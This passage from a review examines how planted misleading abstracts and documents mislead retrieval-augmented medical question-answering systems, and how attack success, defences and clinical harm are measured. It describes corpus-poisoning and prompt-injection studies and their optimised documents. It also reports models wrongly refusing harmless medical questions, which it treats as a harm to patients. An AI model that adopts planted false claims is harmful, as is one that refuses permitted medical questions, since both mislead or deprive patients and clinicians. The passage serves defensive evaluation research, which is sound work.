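The gap had different causes in the two sets, however. In the world-events set, the retriever still returned the document-level documents in 89.7% of trials, perhaps because there was less competition in a collection of only about 3,110 documents. Almost all of the loss came from adoption, which fell from 74.8% to 17.5%. On BioASQ, retrieval and adoption contributed about equally, but that shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

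Changing the search stage made little difference on BioASQ. The end-to-end rates for the two targets were 56.9% and 17.0% when the team combined embeddings with BM25, the word-matching method, and 56.6% and 17.3% with a reranker. In both cases, the first rate was a little over three times the second. Starting from a reworded copy of the source abstract lowered the rates to 52.4% and 16.8%, but the ratio was still about three.

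The reranking result seems to conflict with *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, which reports that many existing attacks become much weaker after reranking. The paper's explanation is that splitting a document into chunks breaks up features spread across the whole text, and rerankers then favour passages that contain an answer. Both findings could be right, because most abstracts fit in one chunk, as in Bal and Puhan's pipeline, so there is little to break up, and the misleading abstracts also contain what looks like an answer.

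The BioASQ experiment used abstracts, so its results may not apply to full papers. Splitting a long misleading paper into chunks might separate its false claims from the text that made it rank highly. It might also help the paper rank higher, because each chunk would cover fewer findings and could match a specific question better than the whole paper.

### One source per question

For each question, Chen and colleagues used a retriever to select the linked abstract most similar to the question. They then made the misleading document from that abstract.

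The other linked abstracts apparently stayed in the searchable collection, which affects how much genuine evidence was available to the model. With only one abstract per question, the collection could have held at most 4,012 documents, but it held about ten times as many. An appendix describes the main experiment as having one correct source document and one misleading document, which might suggest that the other abstracts were removed.

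The numbers also match a public dataset on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, byczong's *rag-mini-bioasq*. It has 4,012 training questions and 40,181 passages, the same number of passages as in Bal and Puhan's evidence base. The dataset is a cleaned-up version of tillwenke's *rag-mini-bioasq*, which is based on the training data for the 2023 contest. A listing of its contents, *rag mini bioasq*, shows that each question has 1 to 157 linked passages.

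The other abstracts therefore very likely stayed searchable. This is an inference from matching counts, but one of the study's results supports it. The simplest version of the team's method reached the top five in only 47.2% of fact-level trials. A rewritten copy of the best-matching abstract should usually rank close behind the original unless other relevant abstracts can take those places.

If so, "one source per question" describes how the team made the misleading documents, not what the model read. In many trials, the five retrieved documents probably included several genuine abstracts with the right answer. That makes the 59.3% more worrying than it would be if the model had read one true abstract and one false one. However, the rates don't show how many genuine abstracts the model had in each trial. The next section covers the team's separate test of adding more correct documents.

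Choosing the most similar abstract has the opposite effect, because it gives the misleading document an advantage. Each misleading document is based on the linked abstract that best fits the question used in the trial. A bad paper in PubMed would rarely fit a clinician's question so closely.

The simplification also works better for some questions than for others. One question in the public dataset asks which company produces Eligard, a prostate cancer drug, and has only one linked abstract, so the simplification loses nothing. Another asks about mobile phone use and glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and has 17 linked abstracts. BioASQ answers that the association "remains unclear", because some studies found one and others did not. A single designated abstract might report only one side. Reversing its conclusion could then produce a claim that other genuine studies support, making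 it hard to define a misled answer.

### The clinical question behind each rate

The fact-level rate is relevant when someone wants a system to give a particular wrong answer. For instance, a supplement seller might plant a document claiming that the supplement lowers blood pressure. The rate estimates how often the document would mislead people who ask about that claim. It may also give a rough estimate of how often a retracted paper known for one claim would mislead users who ask about that claim directly.

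The document-level rate is useful when the concern is that a paper with many false findings has entered the literature and nobody knows which of them users will ask about. A fabricated trial or a paper-mill product would be closer to this case. For a hospital that wants to know how one such paper could affect its system, 18.8% is the more relevant of the two figures.

Document-level targeting has a lower success rate, but it isn't necessarily the milder problem, because it can still produce more wrong answers in total. Suppose users ask 100 questions about each of the four findings in the walking trial. A fact-level document would mislead about 59 answers, all on the same finding. If the document-level rate held for every finding, a document-level one would mislead about 75, spread over all four. The two totals would be equal at just over three findings. The experiment tested each document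 with only one question, so it can't confirm that the rate would hold across findings.

Both rates also come from documents that the team refined to rank highly and persuade a model, unlike ordinary bad papers. The simplest version of the method comes closer to an ordinary bad paper, although it was still a deliberate rewrite of a well-matched abstract. At the fact level, it misled the system in 24.1% of all trials by the judge's count, or 30.2% if the apparent swap in that table affects every row. Either way, the refinements roughly doubled the end-to-end rate.

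A newer or larger model does not necessarily lower the risk either. When Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, the new model adopted the false claim in 85.9% of the fact-level cases in which the document was retrieved.

None of these figures is the share of clinicians' answers that are wrong because of misleading papers. In every trial, the team had just added a misleading document on the subject of the question. In ordinary use, most questions won't have one, and the share of misled answers would be

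share of questions with such a document × retrieval success rate × ASR among retrieved cases

The experiment estimates only the last two terms. Suppose, for illustration, that one question in 1,000 had a matching misleading document. The fact-level rate of 59.3% would then mean about 6 misled answers in every 10,000, and the document-level rate of 18.8% would mean about 2. The real share of questions with such a document is unknown, and probably varies a great deal between a well-studied drug and a field with many papers from paper mills.

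As in Xian and colleagues' experiment, the misleading documents also faced less competition than they would in all of PubMed, which has more than 800 times as many records as this collection. The difference depends on the subject, because a rare disease may have only a handful of relevant papers even in PubMed.

A misled answer isn't necessarily harmful, either. BioASQ's experts write questions about biomedical research as well as patient care, and one question in the public dataset asks which software package can analyse interactions between parts of the genome. A wrong answer to that question would waste a researcher's time, but it would count as one misled trial, the same as a wrong answer about a drug dose that could injure a patient.

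## When correct and misleading documents are retrieved together

A retriever usually returns several documents, so a misleading abstract will often reach the model alongside sound ones. If four abstracts report that rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women and a fifth reports the opposite, a language model might give less weight to the fifth, as a careful reader would. Sound abstracts could also help during retrieval, because the retriever passes on a fixed number of documents and each sound one in the top k leaves less room for misleading ones.

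Correct documents don't always protect a model from misleading ones retrieved with them. The model may not consider how many documents support each answer, and it may rely on the one that answers the question most directly, even if that document is misleading. In experiments, correct documents reduce the damage but often don't undo it, and retrieving more documents doesn't reliably add protection.

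### One correct and one misleading document

Besides their single-document test, Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a helpful web page together with a misleading document, in both orders and with up to ten pairs per question. The table shows the percentage of answers that were medically correct.

| Questions and misleading document | Misleading document alone | Helpful page first | Helpful page second |
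|---|---|---|---|
| General health, fabricated from scratch | 1.7 | 39.1 | 45.0 |
| General health, modelled on harmful pages | 7.4 | 41.1 | 48.8 |
| COVID-19, modelled on harmful pages | 54.9 | 68.3 | 76.7 |

The general health questions were worded to assume the right answer. The study labels the COVID-19 row as neutral wording, but the row's 54.9% matches the study's single-document result for questions that assume the right answer, so all three rows probably use that wording.

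Adding the helpful page raised accuracy substantially, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the fabricated document. GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the same general health questions correctly with no document, so a clinician would have received more correct answers without a search than with one that returned both documents.

In all three rows, the model did six to eight points better when the helpful page came second. Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that order hardly matters, because the confidence intervals for the two orders mostly overlap. But overlap is a weak test here, since both orders used the same questions.

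Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026), in *HealthContradict*, tested the effect of document order on a larger scale. Their dataset has 81 yes/no health questions and 920 pairs of web pages, with one page in each pair giving the right answer and the other the wrong one. No page appears in more than one pair. Like Amirshahi and colleagues, they took the material from the TREC contests, so the two studies may share some questions. They prompted the model to answer only yes or no, based on the pages supplied.

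In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) repeated the test on six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, including two that Zhang and colleagues had used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No page | Correct page only | Incorrect page only | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
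| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Average of six open models (Han and colleagues) | 82.4 | 91.6 | 42.5 | 82.5 | 71.4 |

In every row, adding the correct page to the incorrect one raised accuracy a great deal, but only GPT-4o did better with both pages, in either order, than with no pages. The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten Llama 3.1 8B by at least 14 percentage points when both pages were present.

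Order mattered more here, and in the opposite direction. GPT-4o lost 13 points when the incorrect page came first. All six models in Han and colleagues' test also did worse in that order, and reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of their answers. Amirshahi and colleagues used different models and let them answer in free text, and either might explain the difference. The effect also varied between studies of the same model. Meditron3-8B scored almost the same in both orders in Zhang and colleagues' test. In Han and colleagues' test, which used the same pages and almost the same prompts, it scored 78.5% with the correct page first and 71.3% with the incorrect page first.

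Developers therefore can't assume that the best evidence belongs first or last. Many systems list documents by retrieval score, so a misleading document that closely matches the question would often come first. GPT-4o and all six open models do worse when the misleading document is first.

A model's confidence is only a partial warning that the documents conflict. Han and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no", then compared it with accuracy. The average gap was 6 percentage points with the correct page, 17 with both pages and the incorrect one first, and 46 with the incorrect page alone. When the models answered only the quarter of questions on which they were most confident, accuracy rose by 9.7 points with both pages and the incorrect one first, but fell by 2.1 points with the incorrect page alone.

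### Pools of ten passages

Working systems usually retrieve more than two documents. In another test, Amirshahi and colleagues cut all their documents into overlapping passages of 512 words and used a reranker to select the ten highest-ranked passages for each question. GPT-4.1 then answered from those passages.

When the questions were worded neutrally, only 24.9% of answers about COVID-19 and 13.0% of answers about general health agreed with the medical truth. Wording the questions to assume the right answer raised these figures to 43.7% and 17.3%.

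These results largely reflect how the team built the collection. It contained six false documents written by language models for every helpful page, so these false documents made up about 78% of the collection before any ranking. The reranker made the imbalance worse, as 92% to 94% of the passages it selected came from the model-written false documents and only 5% from helpful pages. This is useful evidence that a reranker can rank false passages above sound ones, but few real collections would start with such a high share of false documents.

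The team then fixed the proportions, using pools of either eight helpful passages followed by two misleading ones or eight misleading passages followed by two helpful ones.

With eight helpful passages, GPT-4.1 was nearly always right. It scored 100% on general health questions that were neutral or assumed the right answer, regardless of the kind of model-written falsehood it was shown. With eight fabricated passages and two helpful ones, it scored 4.35% on general health and 24.95% on COVID-19, even when the question assumed the right answer. When the eight misleading passages were reworded from harmful pages instead, it still got about 90% of the COVID-19 questions right.

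The majority documents always came first in these pools, so the test can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their order. The test is also small. The published percentages are all close to multiples of 1/16 for COVID-19 and 1/23 for general health, which suggests that the test used 16 and 23 questions, with one answer each. If so, 4.35% is one correct answer out of 23, but the difference between one correct answer and 23 is still far too large to be due to chance.

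A model that follows the majority of its retrieved documents is safe only when that majority is right. For example, a pool of documents on hormone therapy and heart disease, with eight older observational abstracts and two reports of the later randomised trial, would look much like the misleading pools in this test, even though none of the documents were fabricated.

### Adding abstracts to the collection

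Amirshahi and colleagues chose which documents went into their collection or prompt. The BioASQ experiment in *MIRAGE* is closer to ordinary use, because a retriever picks five documents from a mostly genuine collection. In supplementary tests, *MIRAGE* varies the number of correct and misleading documents. The ASR again counts only trials in which the retriever returned a misleading document.

| Change to the collection | Fact-level ASR | Document-level ASR |
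|---|---|---|
| One correct and one misleading document | 78.34% | 46.77% |
| Five correct documents, one misleading | 63.04% | 37.60% |
| One correct document, five misleading | 90.20% | 53.90% |

The extra correct documents, which gave the same correct information in different words, lowered the attack success rate (ASR). They also took up some of the five retrieval places, so the retriever returned the misleading document less often. If retrieval had stayed at its original level, the attack's end-to-end success rate would still have fallen from 59.3% to 47.7% at the fact level and from 18.8% to 15.1% at the document level. The actual drop was therefore somewhat larger.

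That protection is worthwhile but far from complete. The phrase "one correct document" also probably understates how much sound evidence was available from the start, since BioASQ's other linked abstracts very likely stayed searchable.

The extra misleading documents reworded the same false claim. Adding copies can only raise the chance that the retriever returns at least one, so the end-to-end rates must have been at least 68.3% and 21.7%. False claims are also repeated in real literature, such as when a paper mill sells several versions of a manuscript or when later articles cite a bad paper, as happened with bixonimania. A model cannot easily distinguish this repetition from independent findings.

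Changing the search method had much less effect, as the previous section described. Keyword search and reranking still rank documents by relevance, and the misleading abstracts were relevant.

### Why reading more documents can look protective

If sound documents dilute a false one, one defence is to retrieve more documents, which security researchers call context expansion. *MIRAGE* tested this by raising the number of retrieved documents from 5 to 10 and 20, with a single misleading document in the collection. The last column is the product of the two before it, as in the previous section.

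| Target | Documents retrieved | Retrieval success rate | ASR among retrieved cases | End-to-end success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact level | 5 | 75.7% | 78.34% | 59.3% |
| Fact level | 10 | 85.9% | 68.10% | 58.5% |
| Fact level | 20 | 95.1% | 62.78% | 59.7% |
| Document level | 5 | 40.2% | 46.77% | 18.8% |
| Document level | 10 | 52.7% | 31.88% | 16.8% |
| Document level | 20 | 70.8% | 26.98% | 19.1% |

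With context expansion, the ASR falls by about 16 points at the fact level and 20 at the document level, but the share of all questions with a misled answer hardly changes. The small dip in that share at ten documents in the document-level test could be chance.

With 5 documents, the retriever returned the misleading one in 757 of 1,000 fact-level trials, and 593 answers adopted its claim. With 20, it returned the misleading document in 951 trials, and 597 answers adopted the claim. The ASR fell because its denominator grew by 194 trials while the number of misled answers grew by only 4. In those 194 trials, the misleading document ranked between 6th and 20th, so a system that read only 5 documents would not have shown it to the model.

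Dilution may still have prevented some misled answers. If the longer prompt cut the ASR among the original 757 trials to 65%, or 492 misled answers, the other 105 would have come from the 194 new trials. It may also be that dilution had no effect on the original trials and only four of the new ones produced misled answers. The published rates fit both explanations, but the first is more likely because additional correct documents lowered the ASR in the team's other test.

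The same calculation changes the comparison with other ways of making misleading documents. *MIRAGE* reports that these methods lose much of their effect as the number of documents grows, which is true of their ASRs. But for PARADOX, the fact-level end-to-end rate rose from 25.2% with 5 documents to 29.8% with 20, and the document-level rate from 6.0% to 9.3%. Its documents seldom ranked in the top five, so retrieving more documents mainly made them more likely to reach the model.

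Adding correct documents to the collection helped because they took some of the five places in the search results. Retrieving more documents keeps the original five, so any misleading ones among them remain and lower-ranked misleading ones are added. A hospital that raised its system's limit from 5 documents to 20 and tracked only the ASR would record an improvement, even though about as many users as before would receive answers swayed by misleading documents.

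### Disagreement without falsehood

All of these tests treat one side of a conflict as wrong. But medical abstracts often disagree even when none contains a mistake, and the right answer then depends on why they disagree.

Suppose one abstract reports that a drug lowers blood pressure and another reports that it doesn't. If the second trial enrolled only people with severe kidney disease, both findings can be true, and the system should say which patients each one applies to. If both trials were sound and enrolled similar patients, it should report the conflict and say which side is stronger. If the second trial's data were fabricated, the system should leave that trial out, because describing the drug's effect as "disputed" would give the trial an influence it doesn't deserve.

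*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, published in November 2026, tests how well models handle several of these situations, though not fabrication. Its 3,602 reviewed questions each come with two to four PubMed abstracts, in one of four states:

- Compatible: the findings agree or complement each other.
- Apparent conflict: the findings seem opposed, but the study conditions explain the difference. For example, oxidised LDL, a form of "bad" cholesterol, increased the release of a protein called cytochrome c in muscle cells from the human aorta, while a study of a type of white blood cell reported a weaker response.
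- Substantive conflict: the findings are opposed and nothing in the abstracts reconciles them. Some rat studies report that the heart hormone ANP stimulates renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure, and others that it inhibits it.
- Insufficient evidence: the abstracts don't answer the question. One question asks how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the abstracts cover only how prolactin affects sodium.

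Eight models first had to identify the state. In a separate test, they then answered the questions using a prompt that named the state and explained how to handle it. A language model judged whether each answer matched the conclusion that expert reviewers confirmed.

| State | Questions | State identified correctly, average | Answers matching the reviewers' conclusion, range of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
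| Compatible | 1,440 | 80.5% | 83.7–96.4% |
| Apparent conflict | 901 | 47.8% | 72.5–93.0% |
| Substantive conflict | 780 | 50.6% | 4.1–33.9% |
| Insufficient evidence | 481 | 76.7% | 53.0–100% |

The models tended to understate disagreement, labeling 29.7% of the apparent conflicts compatible, so a reader might never learn that a result applied only to certain patients or cells. The models scored much higher on answering these questions, but the team had reworded the questions to name the relevant condition, such as the cell type. Clinicians won't always know which condition matters, so the 93% score probably overestimates how well the models would answer their questions.

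On substantive conflicts, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched the reviewers a third of the time, and GPT-6.1 Terra did so 19.1% of the time. By an automated count, 69.16% of the 5,376 failed answers didn't commit to a main conclusion, and only 1.49% misunderstood the evidence. In 41.9% of its failures, Gemini committed to a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers hadn't chosen.

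Some of these may not be failures. The reviewers kept only questions on which they thought one side had clearly better support, and they gave more weight to randomised trials than to preliminary work. But according to the study, other conclusions may also have some support. For the question about ANP and renin, "studies disagree" seems a reasonable reply from a cautious reader. BioASQ's answer on mobile phones and glioblastoma is a similar hedge, so the same kind of reply could earn credit on one test but not the other. The pass rate also depends on the judge. On a sample of substantive conflicts, a second judge passed 23.6% of the answers and the original judge 14.6%, though these questions were by far the hardest under both judges.

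When a retrieved paper is misleading, a model that explains disagreement away may be more dangerous than one that hedges. The models labelled about a third of the substantive conflicts as only apparent, so they may also invent an innocent explanation for a fabricated result. *MIRAGE* describes a non-medical example. The researchers put a false report of a plane crash on a website they controlled and gave GPT-5 access to it along with genuine news reports. GPT-5 identified the contradiction but favoured the false report, which cited invented official documents, and suggested that the genuine reports might be early accounts. In medicine, a model might similarly attribute a fabricated result to a different dose or patient group.

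The abstracts alone often don't show which kind of conflict it is, because a fabricated trial may look just like a genuine one with an unusual result. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a retraction notice or a failed replication, and in most of these tests the models had none.

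## Counting misled answers and grading their clinical harm

Researchers can use the same answers to measure how easily a system is misled in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which system looks safest. Suppose a hospital tests three systems on 100 questions. It runs each question twice, first with a collection of reliable documents and then after adding one misleading document about that question. The counts below are invented.

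| Out of 100 questions | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: right | 90 | 40 | 80 |
| Second run: misleading document retrieved | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Second run: right | 72 | 30 | 56 |
| Second run: adopts the false claim | 24 | 16 | 9 |
| Second run: wrong in another way | 4 | 54 | 15 |
| Second run: declines to answer | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Second run: cites the misleading document | 42 | 4 | 36 |

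To keep the arithmetic simple, no answer that was wrong in the first run becomes right in the second. The hospital could then report any of six measures:

- Accuracy under false evidence: the share of all questions answered correctly in the second run.
- Accuracy drop: the accuracy in the first run minus the accuracy in the second.
- ASR among answers first correct: of the questions answered correctly in the first run, the share no longer answered correctly in the second.
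- ASR among retrieved cases: of the questions for which the retriever returned the misleading document, the share whose answers adopt its false claim.
- Adoption of the false claim among all questions, which is the end-to-end success rate.
- Citation rate: of the questions for which the retriever returned the misleading document, the share whose answers cite it.

| Measure | System A | System B | System C | Safest to least safe |
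|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under false evidence | 72% | 30% | 56% | A, C, B |
| Accuracy drop | 18 points | 10 points | 24 points | B, A, C |
| ASR among answers first correct | 18/90 = 20% | 10/40 = 25% | 24/80 = 30% | A, B, C |
| ASR among retrieved cases | 24/60 = 40% | 16/20 = 80% | 9/60 = 15% | C, A, B |
| Adoption among all questions | 24% | 16% | 9% | C, B, A |
| Citation rate | 42/60 = 70% | 4/20 = 20% | 36/60 = 60% | B, C, A |

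The last column contains all six possible rankings of the three systems. System B has the smallest accuracy drop mainly because it had few right answers to lose. It also has a low citation rate, although it adopts the false claim in 16 of the 20 cases where it retrieves the document. System C often cites the document to reject it, which raises its citation rate.

How refusals are counted also affects the ranking. System C declines to answer 20 questions that it got right in the first run, and the third measure counts these refusals as failures. If the hospital counted only wrong answers, System C's ASR on this measure would fall from 30% to 5% (4/80), and it would move from last place to first.

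Real results can change in the same way. In *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bondarenko and Viehweger, 2024), which model was most robust depended on the measure, as described earlier.

Adoption among all questions is probably the most useful single figure for a hospital choosing a complete system, because it estimates how many users would receive the false claim. The hospital should also consider accuracy, since a system that declined every question would have an adoption rate of 0%. ASR among retrieved cases is better for comparing language models that receive the same documents. If the systems have different retrievers, ASR is calculated on a different set of questions for each system.

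### When two success rates can be compared

Published studies use the term "attack success rate", or similar figures, for quite different things.

| Work | What counts as misled | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Bondarenko and Viehweger | Right without context, wrong with false context | Apparently all questions |
| *MedMisBench* | Right at first, then wrong | Questions first answered correctly |
| Wang and colleagues | Switches to the passage's wrong answer | Questions first answered correctly |
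| Linzmayer and Elhadad | Chooses the option the false text supports | All questions |
| *MIRAGE* | Wrong, and reflects the misleading document | Questions for which the document was retrieved |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing such rates. Its examples are jailbreaks, attempts to make a model break its safety rules, but the reasoning applies equally to misleading documents.

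The first condition is that the two rates estimate comparable quantities. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another would not meet this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Comparing *MedMisBench*'s average ASR of 51.5% with *MIRAGE*'s 78.34% would be a similar mistake, because *MedMisBench* counts how often models lose right answers, while *MIRAGE* counts how often they adopt false claims.

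The second condition is that the measurements are valid, meaning the scoring method identifies the answers it is supposed to. A larger sample doesn't correct a scorer that consistently counts rejected claims as accepted.

### How reliable the scorers are

A program can score a yes/no answer by matching it to the expert's, but free-text answers need interpretation. Bondarenko and Viehweger had GPT-4o-mini decide whether each free-text answer meant the same as the expert answer, although GPT-4o-mini was also one of the four models tested. This method can detect a wrong answer, but it can't show whether the false context caused the error.

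*MIRAGE* used two scorers besides its LLM judge, GPT-5 mini. One was an entailment classifier, an older and smaller kind of model that decides whether one text logically implies another. The other recorded whether the answering model chose the misleading document as its source.

The team checked the scorers' labels against human labels on questions about world events. For the five document-creation methods that misled any answers, the judge's labels had a cosine similarity of between 0.96 and 1.00 with the human labels, while the classifier's had a similarity of between 0.45 and 0.57.

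For yes/no labels, the cosine formula reduces to

similarity = b / √(j × h)

where j is the number of answers the scorer labels as misled, h is the number people label as misled, and b is the number both do. Answers that both consider sound don't count at all. The measure also makes no allowance for chance. If people labelled 75% of answers as misled, a scorer that labelled every answer as misled would get √0.75, or about 0.87.

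That is close enough to 0.96 to be a concern for *MIRAGE*'s own documents, since the judge labelled 74.8% of those answers as misled. The evidence is stronger for the prompt-injection method. Only about 27% of its answers were misled, so labelling every answer as misled would score about 0.52, while the judge scored 1.00. Together, the results suggest that the judge was accurate on these questions.

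The classifier labelled only 23.2% of the answers for *MIRAGE*'s documents as misled, against the judge's 74.8%. If people agreed with the judge's total, then by the same formula a similarity of 0.54 means that the classifier was right about roughly 96% of the answers it flagged but missed about 70% of the misled ones. On BioASQ it flagged 10.44% at the fact level, against the judge's 78.34%. The order of effectiveness also changed, with PARADOX and PoisonedRAG both slightly ahead of *MIRAGE* by the classifier's count.

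#### Why the check may not carry over to BioASQ

Judging a biomedical answer can require specialist knowledge. A judge may need to recognise that two names refer to the same gene, or decide whether "the association remains unclear" contradicts an expert who wrote "no association". The check on world events doesn't show how well GPT-5 mini judges such answers.

It also covered only fact-level targets, where there is one false claim to look for. At the document level, the judge has to decide whether a wrong answer reflects anything in a document with several false claims. This makes both false positives and false negatives more likely, so the document-level ASR of 46.77% is less certain than the fact-level one. The judge's instructions also identified the document as malicious, which may have encouraged the judge to find an influence.

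A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a judge catches a share s of misled answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the relation between the true rate p and the observed rate is

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the judge catches 90% of misled answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, an observed rate of 46.77% corresponds to a true rate of about 49%. If it wrongly flags 20%, the true rate is about 38%. These error rates are hypothetical, because the team published only the cosine similarities. Anyone repeating the experiment could estimate the judge's actual error rates by having biomedical experts label a few hundred BioASQ answers for each target.

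#### What the citation measure captures

The citation measure comes from the separate run in which the model had to pick a single document. This shows which document the model selects as most useful, but not how often a clinician would see the misleading document in a list of references. The model also cannot compare sources or cite a document to rebut it. For PARADOX, the model chose the misleading document in 31% of fact-level cases on BioASQ, while the judge rated 65% of answers in the main run as misled. A hospital that monitored only citations could miss many misled answers.

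How well the citation measure tracks misled answers depends on the type of document. On the world-events questions, its similarity to human labels ranged from 0.48 to 0.90.

### Grading the harm

Success rates give a wrong gene name the same weight as a wrong drug dose. The benchmark *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) instead grades medical answers by how badly they could hurt a patient.

Much of the benchmark's retrieved material is false medical content, such as exaggerated evidence, missing safety warnings and altered doses, although the benchmark is named for prompt injection. The questions come from two public medical datasets, MedQA and PubMedQA. One part of the test puts the attacker's text in the user's question, while the part more relevant here puts it in a document that the model receives as if the system had retrieved it. The results therefore apply only to cases where the system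 has already retrieved such a document.

An LLM judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, graded each answer from 0 to 4. The upper grades are tied to scales that clinicians use for treatment side effects and medication errors.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Safe and correct |
| 1 | Minor inaccuracy with no clinical effect |
| 2 | Moderate: could mislead |
| 3 | Serious: could cause harm |
| 4 | Critical or catastrophic |

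In *MPIB*, the ASR is the share of all attacked cases graded 2 or higher, and the clinical harm event rate (CHER) is the share graded 3 or higher. Subtracting the CHER from the ASR gives the share graded exactly 2.

The two rates can differ greatly. With misleading documents and no defence, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and BioMistral-7B all had an ASR of 59.4%, or 38 of 64 cases. But Qwen gave a seriously harmful answer in only one case, while Llama did so in 24 and BioMistral in 25. A hospital that compared only the ASRs would miss this difference.

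A defence can also affect the two rates differently. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to put its system instructions ahead of the retrieved text, its ASR rose from 57.8% to 75.0%, while its CHER barely changed, from 20.3% to 21.9%.

#### Missing and disputed grades

These rates depend heavily on the judge. Across both parts of the test, 27.2% of the judge's outputs weren't in a usable format, and Lee and colleagues counted these as unsafe in their main results. They describe this as the cautious choice for a safety test, but in a comparison between models it can make a formatting problem look like clinical harm.

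MedGemma 27B's published CHER with misleading documents is 26.6% (17 of 64 cases), but a second table in the study gives 3.1% (2 of 64). The difference of 15 cases matches the difference in the model's ASR between the same two tables, so 15 grades were evidently unusable. Excluding them would give a CHER of 4.1% (2 of 49). The comparison between Qwen, Llama and BioMistral is much more reliable, because at most three of the 64 grades for each model were unusable.

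Changing the judge had an even larger effect. When the attack was in the user's question, Qwen-2.5-72B found serious harm in 50% to 88% of gradable answers, depending on the model that wrote them. Qwen-2.5-32B found it in 0% to 38%, and Mixtral-8x7B in at most 2%. Llama-3.1-70B, an alternative judge, ranked the models in much the same order as the main judge, with a correlation of 0.86. *MPIB* therefore provides good evidence that moderate and serious harm can diverge, but it is a weak guide to how common either is.

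Two physicians also graded 300 answers without knowing which model had written them. They agreed 97.3% of the time on whether an answer should be graded 3 or higher. On the full scale, their weighted kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.62. These figures show that clinicians can apply the scale fairly consistently. But as Lee and colleagues point out, they don't show whether the judge's grades match the physicians' grades.

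#### Refusing can also be harmful

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues tested newer models with misleading documents and no defence. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 64 cases without giving a seriously harmful answer. That is encouraging, but with so few cases, either model's true rate of such answers could still be as high as about 5%.

The judge classed 52 of GPT-5.5's 64 answers as refusals and graded 26 at 2 or higher for harm. These add up to 78, so at least 14 answers were in both groups. Either the judge was inconsistent or it graded some refusals as harmful.

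The second explanation is plausible because withholding advice can hurt a patient. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on consultations between doctors and had experts grade the possible errors. Individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly by leaving out something that should have been done. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

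*IatroBench* (2026) scores harmful advice and harmful omissions separately. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harmful advice and 1.13 for omissions. Claude Opus, one of the six models tested, was also the judge, so comparisons between models need some caution. Both studies show why a low ASR achieved by refusing to answer isn't necessarily good for patients, though neither planted misleading documents.

A benchmark also needs harmless questions, to test whether a system refuses when nothing is wrong. *MPIB* includes such questions, and among the answers to them that received a usable grade, the rate of mistaken refusals ranged from 0% for BioMistral-7B to 38.2% for Meditron-7B.

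### False answers introduced by a defence

A defence changes how a system handles every question, including ones it would have answered correctly. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, October 2026) examined whether defences create new false answers while removing others. It used 100 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, so the numbers don't carry over directly to medicine.

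They ran each question under four conditions: with and without planted false passages, and with and without a defence. In the two runs with planted passages, P is the share of questions for which the defence removes the false answer, and J is the share for which it introduces one. The net benefit is

N = P − J

They also calculated H, the increase in false answers that the defence causes when nothing has been planted. A defence could have a high P and still be useless if J were just as high.

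TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and checks the rest against the model's own knowledge, at first appeared to cause as many misled answers as it prevented. With one planted passage for each HotpotQA question and no defence, Llama 3 8B's answers contained the planted false answer for 60 questions. TrustRAG removed it from 20 of those answers but introduced it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only prevented attacks would suggest that TrustRAG had stopped a third of them.

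This count came from a simple text search, which can't distinguish "the answer is X" from "one passage says X, but this is wrong". Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed pairs of answers. They confirmed 16 of the 20 cases where TrustRAG appeared to prevent a false answer, but only 6 of the 20 where it appeared to introduce one that the undefended system hadn't given. In the other 14, the answer mentioned the false claim without endorsing it. TrustRAG therefore performed better than the original count indicated.

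The team also had an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, score the answers without being told which defence produced them. The table shows the HotpotQA results with one planted passage. KeywordAgg answers from each passage separately and then combines the results. The last column gives results for a simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence.

| Out of 100 answers | No defence | TrustRAG | KeywordAgg | Caution instruction |
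|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the false answer, nothing planted | 17 | 29 | 7 | 4 |
| Contains the false answer, one passage planted | 60 | 60 | 60 | 72 |
| Endorses the false answer, one passage planted | 35 | 11 | 34 | 61 |
| Judge uncertain, one passage planted | 9 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

TrustRAG and KeywordAgg appeared equally ineffective when measured by text search. By the judge's count, TrustRAG cut endorsed false answers by more than two-thirds, while KeywordAgg had almost no effect. On Natural Questions, where lower scores are also better, KeywordAgg did better by text search (42, against 46 for TrustRAG), but TrustRAG did better by the judge's count (7, against 20 for KeywordAgg). The caution instruction worsened results by both methods on both sets.

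In a blind check of 100 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, the judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement for 69 and agreed with people on 64 of those. Its verdict was uncertain for another 26. Counting uncertain answers as safe would make a defence look better than the evidence supports.

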